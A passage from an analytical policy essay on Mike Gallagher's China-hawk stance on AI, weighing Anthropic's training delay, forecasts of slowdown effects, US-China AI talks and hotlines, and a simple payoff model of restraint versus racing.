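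He also does not appear to have commented on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although it directly affected his employer, Palantir. Axios reported in November 2024 that Palantir had partnered with Anthropic and Amazon to offer Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies. In early 2026 Anthropic demanded that nobody use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from government contracts, and Anthropic sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

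A source told Jeans and Stone of Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Palantir declined to comment. Karp, its chief executive, has talked about the dispute, but his opinions are not evidence of what Gallagher thinks. Gallagher's view would be useful to know, because in 2023 he left open whether a company may set stricter guardrails than the Pentagon's.

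### The cost of slowing alone

If Gallagher is right that China would press on regardless, an American slowdown would give away part of the US lead. Many people who worry about loss of control accept this. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

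Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came even closer to Gallagher's view, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei shares Gallagher's fear of a Chinese lead, but he thinks the industry has to slow down, and he wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

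In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. It also wanted to improve the security around its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

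The real effect is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) reported the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thought it slightly too low. Anthropic postponed a training run, but its research continues.

Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's commitments, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable AI. He estimated that keeping to this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All of these figures are rough because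 they depend on a model of events that have not happened yet.

If they are even roughly right, one company can delay briefly without giving China much. Three days is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. But Gallagher worries about the whole country falling behind, and Anthropic's decision did not bind its American competitors, so it hardly tests his concern. A delay this short also gives very little time to make AI safer.

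Gallagher's worry has force against a longer pause. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the CCP seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. But Beijing would take the pause as weakness and use the time, if Gallagher is right about how such regimes respond to accommodation.

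Gallagher's own account of China complicates his doubts about a pause. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing AI development in the United States would slow China too, because the American models Chinese companies learn from would be less capable and there would be less to steal. Gallagher has long complained that the CCP gets much of its technology from the United States. If it gets as much as he says, an American slowdown would also slow China, though by less once Washington had stopped the leaks, as he wants it to.

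The same complaint gives him a reason to like at least part of what Anthropic is doing. A thief who copied the weights of a leading model would wipe out much of the American lead at once, so taking a few weeks to protect the weights could save more time than it uses.

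## The case for cooperating with China on AI risk

Most people who argue for working with China on AI risk don't mention Gallagher. They are answering a wider view, which he shares, that the United States is in a race with China and must not slow down. But Musk made the case to Gallagher directly. Others have since made it in more detail, including two witnesses before the select committee Gallagher used to chair.

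### Different races

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, told the committee in June 2025 that the United States is in two AI races with China. One is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. He described the other, toward superintelligence, as humanity racing against time and its own creation. He said that if any country, particularly a hostile one, built superintelligence under present conditions, everyone could face an existential crisis.

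Beall recommended much the same policies as Gallagher for the race for advantage. He wanted to stop Chinese military researchers from buying, stealing or downloading American technology. He also wanted deregulation, faster exports of American AI to allies, and a Pentagon that adopts new systems in days. But he said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing on that subject alone, and thought a treaty might be possible if each side could verify what the other was doing.

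So Beall supports competition and disagrees with Gallagher only on whether to seek an agreement with Beijing about the most dangerous systems. But the same companies and chips are in both races. Deregulation meant to win the commercial race would probably speed up the other one too, and Beall didn't say where a treaty would draw the line between them.

Ten months later the committee heard from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In his published testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The spending fits this, as Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three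 years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion this year.

Chan also supports competition. He called export controls critical and said the United States must keep an edge in its best models. He disagrees with Gallagher slightly more than Beall does, because he thinks the controls slow China only in the near term and may speed up its chip industry later. He also wants the two countries to consider common safety protocols, partly because someone planning an attack could split the work between American and Chinese models to avoid detection.

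Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for about two decades, goes furthest. In a mid-2026 podcast interview with Lindsay, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called the claim that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". His evidence is that China already regulates AI more than the United States or Europe. Companies must get their models certified before release, and by his count the Chinese internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 of them. Other rules cover deepfakes, addictive content and virtual girlfriends and boyfriends, and AI companies are liable for harm they cause.

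This evidence supports a narrower claim than Graylin's. He concedes that regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much". That is a good answer to Gallagher's worry that rules will stifle innovation, because China has had many rules and stayed close behind the United States. But it doesn't show that China would match an American slowdown. Some of the checks are also meant to keep models in line with official messaging, and a government can enforce those checks strictly while pushing for more capable AI.

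### What the two countries could do together

Graylin thinks terrorists and hackers are a more likely danger than losing control of AI or an attack by one government on the other. He proposes hotlines that both sides would answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for a state attack. He also wants the two governments to warn each other about security holes in their banks and power grids. He says most machines that synthesize viruses and proteins come from China or the United States, so the two countries could program them to reject dangerous sequences.

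He also wants a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, for AI. Countries would pool their data centers to build one very capable model, and companies would adapt it for their own customers.

Gallagher's example of gain-of-function research is a reasonable objection to some of these proposals. A joint model would give Beijing a share in the most advanced AI, and a list of security holes in American banks would be useful to Chinese hackers until the banks fixed them. The objection applies much less to hotlines and limits on synthesis machines, which give away little.

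Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two countries don't have to trust each other first, only to admit that they share some weaknesses. He proposes that they name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents and set emergency procedures. In the early hours of a crisis, that would help each government find out what had happened and whether the other had meant it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they have to use a crisis hotline.

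The argument for talks that Gallagher, a former intelligence officer, might find easiest to accept is that they provide intelligence on China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talks show Americans where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Without them, she said, Washington would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

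### What the talks have produced

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on May 14, 2024, two days before Gallagher discussed his China strategy at Hudson. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their commitment included no way to check compliance.

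Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a limited group because it was so good at cyberattacks. They discussed guardrails and a regular AI dialogue but signed nothing on AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, concluded that the summit had left strategic competition unchanged.

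The meetings that fall produced more. In September the two governments held an AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. At a summit in Washington days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

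The two governments even described the agreement in different words. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses the term "AI".

In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese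 state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. In that account, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, though six other countries and ten companies did. It calls for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The two countries had already agreed to alert each other, so they may have preferred to deal with each other directly.

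After two and a half years of talks, the two countries have agreed to nothing that would make either hold back an AI model. Gallagher could fairly say he expected this. However, Washington wasn't asking for much more. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The talks are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would accept from an American government that wanted limits.

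They do give some evidence on another of Gallagher's worries, that a government that cooperates with Beijing will compete less urgently. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, so Washington was both cooperating and competing, at least that week.

### An illustration with numbers

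An invented example helps show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose two countries must each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one country's payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If the rival restrains itself with probability q, restraint yields 3q on average. If racing while the rival restrains itself yields 4, racing yields 4q + (1 − q) on average, or 3q + 1. That is always more than 3q, so the country should race however much it trusts its rival.

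If racing alone is worth only 2, because an unchecked system endangers the winner too, then the expected value of racing is 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Restraint is better when 3q > q + 1, or when q is greater than one half.

Gallagher rejects restraint for two separate reasons. He expects an American victory to turn out much better than a Chinese one, which pushes the payoff for winning alone toward 4, and he thinks the chance that Beijing would hold back, q, is low. A critic who believes that nobody can control superintelligence has answered only the first reason, because even if winning alone had a payoff of zero, restraint would be better only if q were above one quarter.

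Verification can make cheating less likely and reduce the harm of being cheated. Suppose inspectors caught a violation early enough that restraining alone was worth 0.5 instead of 0. In the case where winning alone is worth 2, the chance of the other side restraining that is needed to justify restraint would then fall from one half to one third. A large technological lead could have the same effect, since the leader would have time to recover. Amodei is therefore consistent in wanting both export controls and an agreement.

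Chinese leaders have to make the same calculation about Washington, and Trump's public statements give them little reason to expect American restraint.

### What Beijing is afraid of

The critics' case depends on Beijing seeing dangerous AI as a problem for China too. Xi said in Washington, and again in Shenzhen, that AI must stay under human control. These statements are weak evidence of that, because Xi gave up nothing by making them and they help China look responsible. Roytburg noted that the Washington statement closely echoed what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before.

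In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee, an Asia Society researcher, says Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. She thinks this worry gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

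But this is mostly a fear of what Americans might do with AI, not of losing control of it. Gallagher could reply that this fear gives Beijing as much reason to catch up as to cooperate. Lee herself expects Chinese leaders to write guardrails while pushing ahead with AI agents.

Gallagher can't entirely dismiss Xi's public words, since he and Pottinger put so much weight on one remark Xi made to Putin on camera. By their own standard, though, the party's internal speeches and documents about loss of control would be the most useful evidence.

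### Keeping an agreement and checking it

The record of past hotlines is a bad sign for cooperation. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. This September, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

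Distillation suggests that an AI agreement with China would be hard to enforce against companies that act quietly and that Beijing can disown. It isn't direct evidence of how China would treat such an agreement, because it didn't break any AI agreement with Washington.

People like Sun reply that the two countries should begin where trust matters least. With a phone line, for example, each side knows immediately if the other doesn't answer. Amodei suggested a similar sequence to the Security Council in September. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments.

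I think this answers Gallagher on hotlines but not on restraint.

 

Unlike a failed hotline, a broken promise not to train a more capable model could go unnoticed. Beall made his treaty conditional on verification for this reason, but the two governments have announced no method for it. Counting chips would help, because the largest training runs need so many of them. But Chan testified that Chinese companies have become good at doing more with less computing power, so a limit based on chips alone would allow more capable models over time.

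### Whether both countries want the same prize

Graylin's favorite evidence that China is in a different race is China's response to Nvidia's H200. Washington offered to sell the chip, which he thinks performs about twice as well as what Huawei makes, and China mostly declined. He argues that a country in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought it. Bessent confirmed in November that there had been a "paucity of orders".

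The refusal fits Gallagher's view just as well, because a government preparing for a long struggle would also avoid depending on its rival's chips. Lee describes a dispute inside China between the leading AI companies, which want the computing power, and security officials, who distrust it. Chan says that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, and that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack chips and money. Their goals might change if they had more of both.

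Chan's testimony also partly supports Gallagher. Gallagher wants the United States to be first in using AI in the economy and the armed forces, and Chan describes China as competing hard in both. The disagreement is about the most advanced systems. If Chinese policymakers aren't trying to build AGI, the United States would give up less by delaying it. Gallagher could answer that Chinese companies are only months behind and might build AGI whatever the policymakers intend.

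### Whether talk of a race speeds it up

Graylin blames the race narrative for excessive American spending and for controls that backfired. He was in China when Washington imposed its chip sanctions, and he told Lindsay that the next day the Chinese government called every one of his friends in the semiconductor business to offer money and help finding customers. Chan's figures also support the claim that the controls backfired. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent.

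This evidence is about export controls, however, not talk. Chan also traces China's effort to build its own chip industry back to the 1990s, with an ambitious national plan in 2014, so the controls sped up something Beijing already wanted. Gallagher can accept that faster progress if the controls keep China short of computing power while it catches up.

More direct evidence suggests that thinking of AI as a race has held back American guardrails. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was wary of further guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead, according to The Straits Times. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that week that his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. If so, companies can still exercise some caution despite the pressure to race.

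George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, says that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the AI competition. Gallagher does take a zero-sum view, since he describes a new cold war that one side has to win. He would answer that Xi thought this way first, and that Beijing will keep competing whatever words Americans use.
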